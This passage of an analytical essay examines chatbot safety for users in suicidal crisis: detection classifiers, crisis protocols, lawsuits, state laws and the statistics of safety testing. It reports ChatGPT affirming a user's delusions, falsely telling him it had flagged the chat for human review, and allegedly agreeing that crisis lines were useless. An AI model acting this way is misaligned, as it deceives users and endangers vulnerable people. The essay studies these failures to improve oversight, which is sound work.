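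A chatbot's filter has the different and easier task of detecting that someone is in distress now, whether or not that person would die within a year. If a user says they want to die and later recovers, the flag was still correct, because they needed a careful reply. The chatbot may also be in use at the critical time. *Passive Sensing in the Prediction of Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors* notes that people often move from thinking about suicide to attempting it within days or hours. Messages sent during that time might show the change, which medical records from the previous year cannot do.

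Even a filter that detected every statement of suicidal thoughts would not find everyone in danger. *Known unknowns and unknown unknowns in suicide risk assessment* reports that these thoughts are only weakly associated with later suicide. Among people with mood disorders, the odds of suicide were about 1.5 times as high for those with suicidal thoughts as for those without, but the margin of error included no difference. For patients treated in hospital after self-harm, Spittal and colleagues recommend assessing everyone's needs instead of relying on a risk score. Similarly, a chatbot's ordinary replies need to be safe enough for the people its filter misses.

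### When a flag changes nothing

Harm can also occur after a filter has detected a risk, or after someone has reported it, if the response is missing or inadequate. A better classifier can fix failures to recognize a risk, but not these failures to act on it.

In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner with no history of mental illness, came to believe that he had made a mathematical discovery on which the fate of the world depended. ChatGPT encouraged him for about three weeks, in a conversation of more than a million words (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly*). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later analyzed the transcripts with Brooks's permission. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025), he reports that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages.

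Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks showed "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% affirmed his uniqueness. OpenAI had developed the classifiers and made them public as part of its research with MIT, apparently the project that Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) describe in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*.

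These classifiers examined the chatbot's replies, so using them did not require knowing whether Brooks was ill. That avoids part of the problem of hidden intentions, because the company can see everything its chatbot writes. However, Adler chose a conversation that had already gone badly wrong, so his analysis does not show how often the same classifiers would flag ordinary conversations. If ChatGPT also agreed unwaveringly with most people who wanted help with an email, the flag would be little help in identifying users in danger.

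Adler ran the classifiers after the event, and Landymore found no public sign that OpenAI was using them on live conversations. Adler told Nolan that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop." There is therefore strong evidence that OpenAI had a tool that could have detected the problem, but weaker evidence that anyone at the company had seen its output and ignored it.

Brooks also reported the problem himself. When he asked ChatGPT to alert OpenAI, it falsely told him that it had marked the conversation for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not do this. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team about severe psychological harm, and the first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations were with an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how the chatbot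 responds to people in distress.

If true, the Raine family's allegations are more direct evidence of a failure to act, because they concern flags that OpenAI's systems produced at the time. The family alleges hundreds of flags on one teenager's account, which would be harder to explain as false alarms than a single flag.

How early a filter activates also matters. Nolan describes Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old with bipolar disorder and schizoaffective disorder, who told ChatGPT in April 2025 that he planned to provoke the police into shooting him. ChatGPT's first replies appeared to encourage his delusions and anger. Its safety filters eventually activated and it urged him to seek help, but police shot and killed him the same day, after he reportedly charged at them with a knife. A test that checked only whether the filter activated at some point in the conversation would count this as a success.

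Even when employees notice the danger, they may disagree about what to do. In February 2026, an 18-year-old carried out a school massacre in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI had earlier closed the attacker's ChatGPT account over discussions of gun violence. Employees had urged the company to tell the police, but it decided not to.

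## What crisis protocols can and cannot do

After a filter or an employee notices that a user may be in danger, the company has to act. Crisis hotlines use a method called QPR, for "question, persuade, refer," which people without clinical training can learn. The responder asks directly about suicidal thoughts, persuades the person to accept help and directs them to it. While preparing their primer, Saltz and Leibowicz heard the suggestion that chatbots could do the same, but most of what companies have built so far only directs users to help.

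### From a helpline number to the police

The mildest step is to include a helpline in the reply. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all do this, and search engines have shown crisis numbers for over a decade. A referral works only if the model includes it, the number is right for the user's country and the user makes the call. Saltz and Leibowicz note that xAI's Grok reportedly gives crisis resources inconsistently.

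A banner like the one on Claude.ai does not depend on what the model writes. Anthropic's published protocol also covers users who want to help someone else. ThroughLine supplies helplines for the user's location from its worldwide directory. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, users can dismiss the banner, and it does not appear again for about two hours. If someone dismisses it and becomes desperate an hour later, only the model's replies can point them to help. Other companies' products built on Claude do not automatically include the banner or Claude.ai's system prompt.

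Claude's crisis resources include a tool for writing a safety plan, which lists a person's warning signs, ways of coping, people to contact and ways to make their surroundings safer. The tool, run by the nonprofit Koko, takes about five minutes and gives people who won't call a helpline something else to do. But Anthropic advises people to make the plan when they feel steadier, so the tool may be more useful before a crisis than during one.

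A company can also switch to a different model, as OpenAI planned to do by moving users in acute distress to a reasoning model. This helps only if the software detects the distress and the second model responds better, and extra reasoning alone may not improve its responses. The second model also receives the conversation so far, including any bad replies from the first.

Since May 2026, adults have been able to choose someone for ChatGPT to alert if they may be at serious risk of self-harm. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the feature, which builds on the alerts that parents of linked teenage accounts could already receive. The chosen contact, who must also be an adult, has a week to accept. If the software later detects such a risk, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then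 review the case, usually aiming to finish within an hour. If they agree that the risk may be serious, the contact receives a brief message that mentions self-harm in general terms and encourages them to check in, without including anything from the chat.

Many users may not know that the feature exists. When NPR (2026) tried it in September, ChatGPT did not mention it to a new user. When she asked about it, ChatGPT first suggested that she was thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature did not yet work in voice conversations, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to a user in distress in typed ones. The company reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers.

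Adoption matters a great deal because the later stages can only help people who have named a contact. Suppose 10% of people at risk have done so, the software detects 90% of their crises, reviewers pass on 90% of those, and the contact gets in touch in time in 70% of the remaining cases. The feature then helps to reach about 5.7% of people at risk (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7). Perfect detection would raise that to only 6.3%, while doubling the number of people who had named a contact would raise it to 11.3%.

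The people who most need a contact may be the least likely to name one. Psychologist Ursula Whiteside told NPR that people in her nonprofit's support groups, who already knew the value of human connection, liked the idea of choosing someone in advance while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, expected more reluctance from people who had never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts. These people often believe they are a burden on others.

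Human review can correct a classifier's mistakes, but a reviewer also needs a way to help. If an adult has not named a contact, ChatGPT has nobody to alert, even if the reviewer correctly concludes that the user is in danger. An hour is also a long wait for someone whose state can change within a single conversation.

The most forceful step is to call the emergency services. As of February 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that contacted the police about a user's risk of suicide or self-harm. A call would help only if the company knew who and where the user was and the responders made the situation better. Alex Taylor had told ChatGPT that he planned to provoke the police into shooting him, so sending officers to his home could have been very dangerous. If only one flag in eight were correct and nobody reviewed the flags, officers would also visit seven people who were not at risk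 for every one who was.

### Recognizing a crisis without acting on it

Several of these steps depend on what the model writes after it recognizes the danger. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the users' messages. Of these conversations, 299 had one user message, and nearly all the others had three.

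Each conversation had its own list of things a good reply should do, each weighted from 1 to 20. A model drafted most of the lists from a clinician's notes, and the clinician then revised them heavily. Suppose naming a crisis line had a weight of 20, asking about immediate safety had 15, and a warm tone had 5. A reply that did everything except name the crisis line would score 20 out of 40, or 50%.

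The researchers tested 25 models and had a panel of three judge models score their final replies. In a sample of 75 conversations, the panel agreed with clinicians somewhat better than the clinicians agreed with one another. The best model, Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4% of the weighted criteria, and the median model met 71.4%. Clinicians' answers met 98.7%, but the clinicians could see the criteria and had usually started from a model's draft. Their score therefore shows that a reply can meet the criteria, but it doesn't measure how well clinicians would do under the same conditions as the models.

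| What the criteria covered | Median model | Best model in this area |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding moralizing | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoiding harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Identifying the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Resources the person could act on | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalation | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Safety disclaimers | 8.3% | 84.6% |

The typical model avoided harmful content very well but was much worse at calming a crisis or directing the person to the right help. The very low score for disclaimers is less worrying than it looks, because the drafting process added a disclaimer criterion to every conversation and clinicians often disagreed about whether a reply met it.

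The most important result for crisis protocols is that a model can recognize a crisis and still fail to offer the right help. In 35.3% of the conversations in which a model met every criterion for recognizing the crisis, it missed at least one resource action that the clinician had specified, such as naming a particular service. Even the best-performing model did this 15.9% of the time.

Still, when Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the responses that missed one action, they found that 94.5% offered some route to human help and 77% named a crisis line or an emergency service. Only 5.5% offered no route at any point in the conversation. If the sample is typical, the model offered no route to human help in about 2% of the conversations in which it fully recognized the crisis (35.3% × 5.5%). In some longer conversations, the model had mentioned a route earlier but left it out of the final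 reply, the only one that was scored.

The models mostly seem able to recognize what their replies lack. The researchers showed each model its own reply beside one that met a criterion it had missed. In cases accounting for 85% of the weight lost on missed criteria, the model could identify which reply better met the criterion but did not prefer to send it. When a reply lacked resources, the models explicitly defended the omission 39.4% of the time. A better risk detector would not change which replies the models prefer, but further training might.

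The models may sometimes have been right to leave something out. Longer replies tended to score higher. The top model's median reply was 747 words, compared with 320 for the models as a group, and adjusting for length moved it from first place to seventh. Some of the extra words were presumably useful, but a person in acute distress may not read a reply that long. Rein and colleagues found only weak evidence that their scores match clinicians' overall judgment of a reply, and they did not measure whether anyone got help.

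### What happens after a referral

A referral helps only if someone follows it and the help is good. Anthropic's guide, which ThroughLine and Koko helped develop, states that studies consistently show crisis counseling reduces distress, but it names none of the studies. Even if the claim is right, it does not establish how many chatbot users will call after seeing a number.

How a person receives a referral also matters. In a "warm handoff," a provider puts the person directly in touch with the next source of care. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research that found warm handoffs significantly more effective than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety. A banner is much more like an electronic referral than a warm handoff. The research did not test chatbots or adults in suicidal crisis, but it gives good reason not to assume that showing a phone number is enough.

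Privacy makes the effect of a banner harder to measure. Anthropic sends no conversations or account details to helplines or Koko, which protects people who might otherwise be afraid to use them, but also means a helpline cannot tell the company whether a particular user called or got better. Lockman told NPR that she wanted to see research on the impact of Trusted Contact before believing it helps save lives.

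People can also drop out before a referral. Saltz and Leibowicz describe Goldberg and Huxley's model of the path to psychiatric care, in which someone must recognize the problem, the person must disclose it, and a referral must lead to care they can get. Cost, waiting lists, stigma and distrust can stop them along the way. A chatbot that someone already confides in may help with disclosure, but giving them a helpline number doesn't shorten a six-month wait for care.

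Fear of involuntary hospitalization keeps some people from calling helplines and can also make them hide suicidal thoughts. People Saltz and Leibowicz consulted, including some with lived experience, described forced rescue as often fraught, especially for minority groups at higher risk of police violence. These accounts are good evidence that forced rescue can cause harm, but they cannot establish how often it does or how many lives it saves.

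Helplines usually keep calls confidential, but a responder may contact emergency services if they believe someone is in immediate danger. A chatbot that hides this exception may get someone to call, but that person may then stop trusting later referrals. The chatbot could instead mention the exception and explain, as Anthropic's guide does, that the responder will typically try to work with the caller first.

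### When the user rejects the helpline

Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal, died by suicide on July 2, 2025. In June 2026 her mother, Kristie Carrier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco. No court has tested her allegations. According to the complaint, as Cyprus Mail reports it, Alice started using ChatGPT in 2023 to solve problems with computers and game consoles, and in 2024 she began asking it what to do about her suicidal thoughts, to which it responded by telling her to contact a crisis line or the emergency services.

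The complaint alleges that the chatbot became more like a friend or therapist as OpenAI updated it to sound more human. When Alice said that she had attempted suicide, it suggested a crisis line again. She replied that crisis lines did not help, and the chatbot allegedly agreed. CFJC Today's *New Brunswick woman sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT led to daughter’s death* (2026) quotes the chatbot as telling her that crisis lines could "feel downright dangerous."

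A month before Alice died, ChatGPT offered to be the person who would stay with her through the crisis, according to Dupré's *These Logs of ChatGPT Allegedly Driving a Suicidal Woman to Her Death*. The day before she died, Alice told it that only death would stop her pain, and it allegedly replied that in her position it would probably feel the same. Global News' *‘My daughter is gone’* (2026) reports that her girlfriend also asked ChatGPT for guidance in those final days, and that it did not urge either of them to get help.

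If the allegations are accurate, ChatGPT's crisis protocol ran more than once but failed. The chatbot offered a helpline, and when Alice rejected it, the chatbot took no stronger action. The complaint says that she mentioned suicidal thoughts more than a dozen times and that OpenAI's systems never ended the conversations or sent them to a human reviewer.

OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said that the version of ChatGPT Alice used is no longer available. A spokesperson told reporters that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical or mental health care, and that the company has continued to improve the chatbot's responses with advice from mental health experts. These statements are relevant to the risk for today's users, but they do not settle what the chatbot should have done in 2025.

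A person who rejects a helpline may have good reasons, such as a frightening call or a long wait. The chatbot could acknowledge the bad experience and still suggest a text line, a different service or a friend who could come over. It would have to do this without arguing with the person or agreeing that no help exists. Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 showed that this is difficult even for newer models.

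But when Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested Claude using accounts representing teenagers, it kept offering crisis resources after testers pushed back or tried to change the subject. The crises were simulated, and none of the testers had Alice's long history with a chatbot. Still, the result suggests that developers can make chatbots less likely to agree with users who reject help.

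### Ending the conversation

The Carrier suit seeks a more drastic remedy, a court order requiring OpenAI to automatically terminate conversations about self-harm, display warnings, and submit to independent safety audits.

Such a hard stop sends a fixed message, which cannot drift over hundreds of turns, praise a delusion or agree that crisis lines are useless. If the software had ended Alice's last conversation when she first mentioned suicide, the chatbot could not have written the later replies that her mother describes. Checking whether a conversation ended also takes an auditor much less work than judging the tone of a thousand different replies.

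A fixed crisis message may reach someone who chose the chatbot because nobody else was available. Saltz and Leibowicz quote McBain and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that referring someone to a helpline may be useful, but that cutting the interaction short could miss a chance to help. Claude can end some abusive conversations, but Anthropic directs it not to when users might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

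Stopping a conversation can also cut off the wrong people. In tests by Rein and colleagues, one model's service returned no reply in 7.5% of conversations overall, but it did so in 34.2% of those in which the user's distress was escalating and in only 0.8% of those about planning suicide.

Ending a conversation when a user expresses suicidal thoughts may teach people to hide their distress. Someone who is cut off after writing "I want to die" can start a new conversation and present the same feelings as a short story. Rein and colleagues cite earlier work which found that clinically inadequate refusals discourage people from seeking help. Abrupt endings may plausibly do the same, but there is little evidence that they do or of how large the effect would be.

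A simple calculation can show why. Let f be the share of at-risk conversations in which the chatbot would cause serious harm if it continued. Let D be the harm in such a conversation and A the harm of cutting off one person. If a stop prevents all the harmful replies, it does more good than harm when

fD > A, or f > A/D.

Suppose a harmful conversation is 200 times as bad as being cut off. Hard stops are then worthwhile if the chatbot would otherwise fail in more than 0.5% of at-risk conversations. A failure rate of 1% is twice that threshold, so hard stops would be worthwhile.

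Now suppose 30% of the people cut off come back with a cover story, and the chatbot fails 2% of them because it no longer recognizes the danger. That adds failures equal to 0.6% of the original conversations. The hard stop then reduces the failure rate only from 1% to 0.6%, which is too little to justify it. The numbers are invented, but they show that a modest amount of concealment can change whether a hard stop is worthwhile.

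It may also be better to stop a chatbot later than at the first mention of suicide. If it responds well at first and gets worse over hundreds of messages, stopping it early loses most of the benefit and prevents little of the harm. Stopping it late then makes more sense, particularly if it has already started to agree with the user's hopelessness. As chatbots improve, f falls and the case for stopping them weakens.

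Companies can also make ending a conversation less harmful. If the chatbot stayed with the user until a trained person joined, A would be much smaller than if the screen only showed a phone number. This warm handoff would require enough people to answer. A company could also make the chatbot always refuse to give dangerous information but continue the conversation. That would limit one kind of failure without abandoning the user, although it would not prevent replies that subtly encourage despair.

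### What the law requires

Several US states now require crisis protocols, mainly for "companion chatbots," which can sustain a human-like relationship with a user. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counted twelve states with such laws by midyear. In June, Canada's government introduced a bill that would require chatbot companies to have crisis intervention protocols, CFJC Today reports.

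California's law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), took effect in January 2026. New York's rules are in *Prohibitions and requirements* (New York State Senate, 2025), and only the attorney general can enforce them, according to Mondaq's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) compares California's law with newer ones in Oregon and Washington, which take effect in January 2027. Oregon's law allows damages of $1,000 per violation, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

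| State | What the crisis protocol must include | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| California | Steps to prevent suicide and self-harm content, including a referral when a user expresses suicidal thoughts | People injured by a violation |
| New York | "Reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts or self-harm, including a referral | The attorney general |
| Oregon | Evidence-based detection, a referral to 988, and further intervention if the user continues to express suicidal thoughts | Private individuals |
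| Washington | "Reasonable methods" of detection, including for eating disorders, a referral, and reasonable measures against content that encourages or describes self-harm | Private individuals, under consumer protection law |

These laws may cover general-purpose chatbots as well as apps sold as companions. California's definition depends on what a chatbot can do, and it exempts productivity tools only if they are used for nothing else. Gluck notes that California's and Washington's definitions could include assistants and tutors. Oregon's is narrower because it requires specific behavior, such as remembering the user and asking unprompted questions about emotional topics.

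Oregon's law comes closest to addressing what allegedly happened to Alice Carrier. It requires a company to use clinical best practices to decide how the chatbot intervenes further when someone continues to express suicidal thoughts after a referral. Gluck points out that the law does not define this additional intervention. It could be anything from another, better-written message to a call from a trained person.

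All four laws require companies to do more than write a protocol. Washington's, for example, requires them to implement the protocol as well as maintain it, and a company that never showed users a referral would probably face legal trouble in any of these states. But none of the laws sets a maximum share of at-risk users the software may miss, or a minimum share who must reach help. Words such as "reasonable" and "evidence-based" set a standard for the company's effort or methods, and a careful company could meet that standard even if its protocol failed some people.

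An earlier version of California's bill would have provided more evidence about whether protocols work. It required regular audits by independent third parties, according to the Legislature's analysis of that version. Amendments replaced the audits with self-reporting, and the bill lost some support after these and other changes, according to a later legislative analysis.

Under the law as passed, companies must publish details of their protocols and, from July 2027, tell the state each year how many crisis referrals they issued. A report of two million referrals might reflect excellent detection, a growing number of users or many false alarms. The earlier version would instead have required companies to report how many times they detected suicidal thoughts. If the state knew that a company had made 2.5 million detections and two million referrals, it could see that at least half a million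 detections had led to no referral. It would still not know how many people the software had missed, or whether anyone who was referred had called.

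## How many conversations a test would need

A company can estimate how often its chatbot fails people in crisis by having staff read a sample of at-risk conversations and count the failures. If they find none, the failure rate is probably low, but how low depends on the sample size.

If the chatbot fails in a share p of at-risk conversations, and the conversations are independent, the chance that n of them contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible, statisticians usually set this chance to 5%:

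(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n log(1 − p) = log 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. If n independent trials show no failure, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The 95% means that a chatbot with a failure rate above 3/n would pass such a test less than 5% of the time. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) credits the formal version of the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

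To show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, a company needs 30,000 at-risk conversations without a failure. If 1% of conversations are at risk, a random sample would need 3 million conversations to include that many. A classifier could pick out the at-risk conversations, but the sample would then exclude the people it misses, and the chatbot may also be more likely to fail those people.

ChatGPT has enough users for such a test. About 1.8 million at-risk people use it each week, which is more than 30,000 every three hours. An app with 15 at-risk users a week would take about 38 years to reach 30,000.

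Grading is harder to scale. At ten minutes each, 30,000 conversations would take one person about two and a half years of full-time work. A judge model is much faster, but if it misses half of the failures, the company needs 60,000 clean conversations to support the same claim.

### When the test finds a failure

If the staff find one failure, the calculation has to include the chance of exactly one as well as the chance of none:

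(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05.

If one conversation in n fails, the highest plausible failure rate is about 4.7/n. For a test of 30,000 conversations, that is about 1 in 6,300, compared with 1 in 10,000 if none fail.

| Failures found in n conversations | Highest plausible failure rate (95% confidence) | Conversations needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
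| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 105,000 |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 170,000 |

The company has to choose the sample size in advance. If it kept adding conversations until the result looked good enough, each check would give it another chance to pass by luck.

A chatbot that meets the target can easily fail the test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 20,000, half the target rate, then 30,000 conversations would contain 1.5 failures on average, and the chance of finding none is only 22%. Even a chatbot with a tenth of the target failure rate would pass only 74% of the time.

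For rare harms, finding one failure is also much more informative than finding none. Kaur considers how well a test with 520 prompts can distinguish a model failure rate of p from a rate half as high. If p is 1%, finding no failures favors the lower rate by about 14 to 1. If p is 1 in 10,000, finding no failures shifts the odds toward the lower rate by only about 3%, while a single failure nearly doubles the odds of the higher rate. Kaur checked eight sets of safety tests and found them large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

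### What the published scores can support

Small samples leave a wide range of plausible failure rates even when they contain failures. In *PresenceBench* (2026), a test of how models adapt to a user's state, human raters found 13 safety failures in 360 cases, or 3.6%, with a 95% interval from 1.9% to 6.1%. The approach the study was testing had six failures in 72 cases and the plain model had one in 72, but the difference was not statistically significant.

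Anthropic's tests of whole conversations about suicide and self-harm appear to be smaller still. For a score s from n independent conversations, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n).

Claude Fable 5.1 scored 60% without a system prompt, with a margin of 14 points. That margin implies about 47 conversations, assuming it is a 95% interval, as Anthropic said the error bars on its December 2025 results were. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 does not give the number of conversations alongside the score. But the scores of the company's Fable and Mythos models on this test are all even percentages, and a set of 50 conversations would explain both the even numbers and the margins.

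The older Fable 5 scored 100% with the Claude.ai system prompt, and the card gives no margin of error for that score. By the rule of three, a perfect score on about 50 conversations is still consistent with a failure rate as high as about 6%.

Fable 5.1 scored 94% with the same prompt, with a margin of 7 points. That would put the failure rate between −1% and 13%. The usual formula works badly for scores near 100%, and the Clopper–Pearson method, which calculates the limits exactly, works better. For three failures in 50 conversations, it gives a range from about 1% to 16.5%.

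*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that even the exact method gives a lower limit of zero for the failure rate when a sample contains no failures. The same perfect score could therefore come from a chatbot that never fails or from one that fails 5% of the time.

The single-message tests are much larger. Fable 5.1 scored 99.30% with a margin of error of 0.34 points, which implies about 2,300 independent messages. If the test with the Claude.ai prompt was the same size, its perfect score rules out failure rates above about 1 in 770. The test covers seven languages, and the evidence would be weaker if many of the messages were translations of one another.

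A margin of error accounts only for chance variation in the sample. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview scored 94% on the multi-turn test, with a margin of 7 points. Two months later, it reported 70% for the same model, with a margin of 13 points, and attributed changes in older models' scores to routine updates of its tests. Fable 5's score with the Claude.ai prompt rose from 96% in June to 100% in September. Changes to the scenarios or the grading can evidently shift a score by more than its margin of error.

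### New scenarios and repeated runs

A company can make a test look much larger by running each scenario many times. Runs of one scenario share the same imaginary user, with the same illness and way of writing, so their results tend to agree. If a test has m scenarios with k runs each, it is worth about

mk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent conversations. Here ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario, which is 0 if their results are unrelated and 1 if they always agree.

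Anthropic's newest test of political influence operations, for example, has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each. If the correlation ρ is 0.5, those 160 conversations give only as much information as about 29 independent ones. Running 50 scenarios 600 times each would produce the 30,000 conversations that the rule of three requires, but at the same correlation they would give only as much information as about 100 independent ones.

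The same effect may make some of Anthropic's published margins too narrow. Anthropic combines results with extended reasoning on and off for its Opus and Sonnet models, but tests its Fable and Mythos models only with extended reasoning on. Without a system prompt, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 63% on suicide and self-harm, with a margin of 10 points, which is what about 100 independent conversations would give. If these were 50 scenarios run once in each setting, and ρ was 0.5, the margin should be about 12 points.

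Repeated runs are still useful for measuring how a model's replies to one message vary. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran each prompt 20 times on a small Llama model. A single run agreed with the majority verdict 92.5% of the time, so testing each prompt once would mislabel about one in 13.

Repeating the same request many times can also reveal failures that a few runs would miss. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five models, including one for help writing a phishing email. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable token, it gave harmful replies to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers let it choose tokens at random and sampled 10,000 replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them. But sampling 10,000 replies to a request for a phishing email doesn't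 test how the model will respond to the next user's delusion.

### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Engineers faced the same problem decades before chatbots. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) describes an earlier requirement that some safety-critical systems have a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one copy of the system.

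In 1993, Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical testing could not establish reliability at this level. Models that predict future reliability from the faults found so far did not reduce the testing enough to make it feasible. They also examined running several separately written programs together, an approach that assumes the programs fail independently. Stacked chatbot safeguards depend on the same assumption.

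Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argued that very high reliability can be harder to demonstrate than to achieve, so a system might be that safe without anyone being able to prove it from tests. For example, if a tester starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely and then sees n conversations without a failure, the chance that the next n will also be free of failures is only about 50%.

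Self-driving cars have to meet a much less extreme standard, but showing that they meet it would still take a great deal of driving. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers in the United States. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

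Some reliability claims can still be supported despite these precedents. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels of reliability that have scientific support "relatively modest." A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is a modest target by aviation standards, and a popular chatbot has far more conversations to sample than a test fleet has miles.

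Eliminating failures in practice is much closer to the aviation problem. Showing that ChatGPT fails fewer than one at-risk user a year would take about 282 million person-weeks without a failure, which is three years of use by all its at-risk users. The test would also need a grader who never overlooked a failure.

### Testing the hard cases and reweighting

One way to need fewer conversations is to concentrate on the kinds most likely to go wrong. The company divides at-risk conversations into groups, tests each group separately, and combines the results:

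overall failure rate = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

Each w is a group's share of real at-risk conversations, and each p is its failure rate in the test.

For example, a company might believe that 1% of at-risk conversations are hard because they are very long or express danger only indirectly. A random sample of 20,000 at-risk conversations would include about 200 hard ones. The company would learn much more about the hard group by testing 10,000 hard conversations and 10,000 ordinary ones instead. If 50 of the hard conversations fail, that group's failure rate is about 0.5%. Multiplying this rate by the group's 1% share gives its contribution to the overall failure rate, about 1 in 20,000.

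The weak point is the ordinary group, because 10,000 conversations without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.03%. This group makes up 99% of at-risk conversations, so it could add about 1 in 3,400 to the overall rate and would then account for most of the remaining uncertainty. Oversampling the hard cases saves effort only if the company already has good reason to believe that the ordinary ones are almost perfectly safe.

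The shares also have to be accurate. If hard cases make up 5% of at-risk conversations instead of 1%, they add 1 in 4,000 to the overall failure rate.

### Making rare replies common

Importance sampling applies a similar correction to the chatbot's replies. Testers alter a model so that it produces harmful replies much more often, sample from the altered model, and then correct for the alteration. If a harmful reply is 10,000 times as likely from the altered model, each appearance counts as only 1/10,000 of a failure. With 100 such replies in 1,000 samples, the estimate for the original model is

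(100 × 1/10,000) / 1,000 = 1 in 100,000.

Angell and colleagues steered their models by adding a fixed pattern to the models' internal activity while the models generated text. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate harm probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies.

The method needs access to the model's internals and to the probability of each reply under both the original and the altered model. The altered model must also be able to produce every kind of harmful reply that the original can. If steering mostly produces open encouragement of self-harm, it may rarely produce a gentle reply that agrees with a delusion, and the estimate will probably be too low.

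Each estimate also applies to only one message. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. So a low estimate for "I'm a burden to everyone" may not apply when another person expresses the same thought in different words.

Low-probability estimation aims to calculate how often a model would produce a rare output across a whole range of inputs. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared two methods of doing this for a particular output from a small language model, with inputs drawn from a precisely defined distribution. Importance sampling searches for inputs that trigger the output, then corrects the estimate for having favored those inputs. Activation extrapolation fits a probability distribution to the model's internal scores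 for each token and uses it to estimate the probability of events too rare to observe. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both methods beat simple random sampling.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, explain how searching for triggering inputs and extrapolating can both fail when an output's probability is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. The search often finds no triggering inputs, so the estimate drops to zero. The main extrapolation method splits the internal activity from each input into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, which turns n observations into n² artificial ones. This method treats the parts as independent when they may not be, and it tends to overestimate the probability of rare outputs.

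Their own method breaks a rare event into steps. A one-in-a-million event might consist of six steps, each with a one-in-ten probability once the previous step has happened. The method estimates each probability separately and multiplies the results. It searches possible states of the model's internal activity for the event, so it depends on a good statistical description of which states are realistic. In two of the three models the researchers tested, it was more accurate than the strongest alternative when they penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally. When they penalized underestimates much more heavily, the older extrapolation method could do better because it tends to overestimate, which may be the preferable error in a test of suicide safety.

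These models had only one, two or four layers, and the event was always the appearance of one particular token. Nobody can define a bad reply to a person with mania that precisely. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) comes closer to commercial systems, with a method that does not need access to a model's internals. Its estimates, for ten open models and two frontier models, cover severe consumption of computing resources. Software can measure that directly, but recognizing harm to a distressed user takes judgment.

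### Extrapolating from the worst test messages

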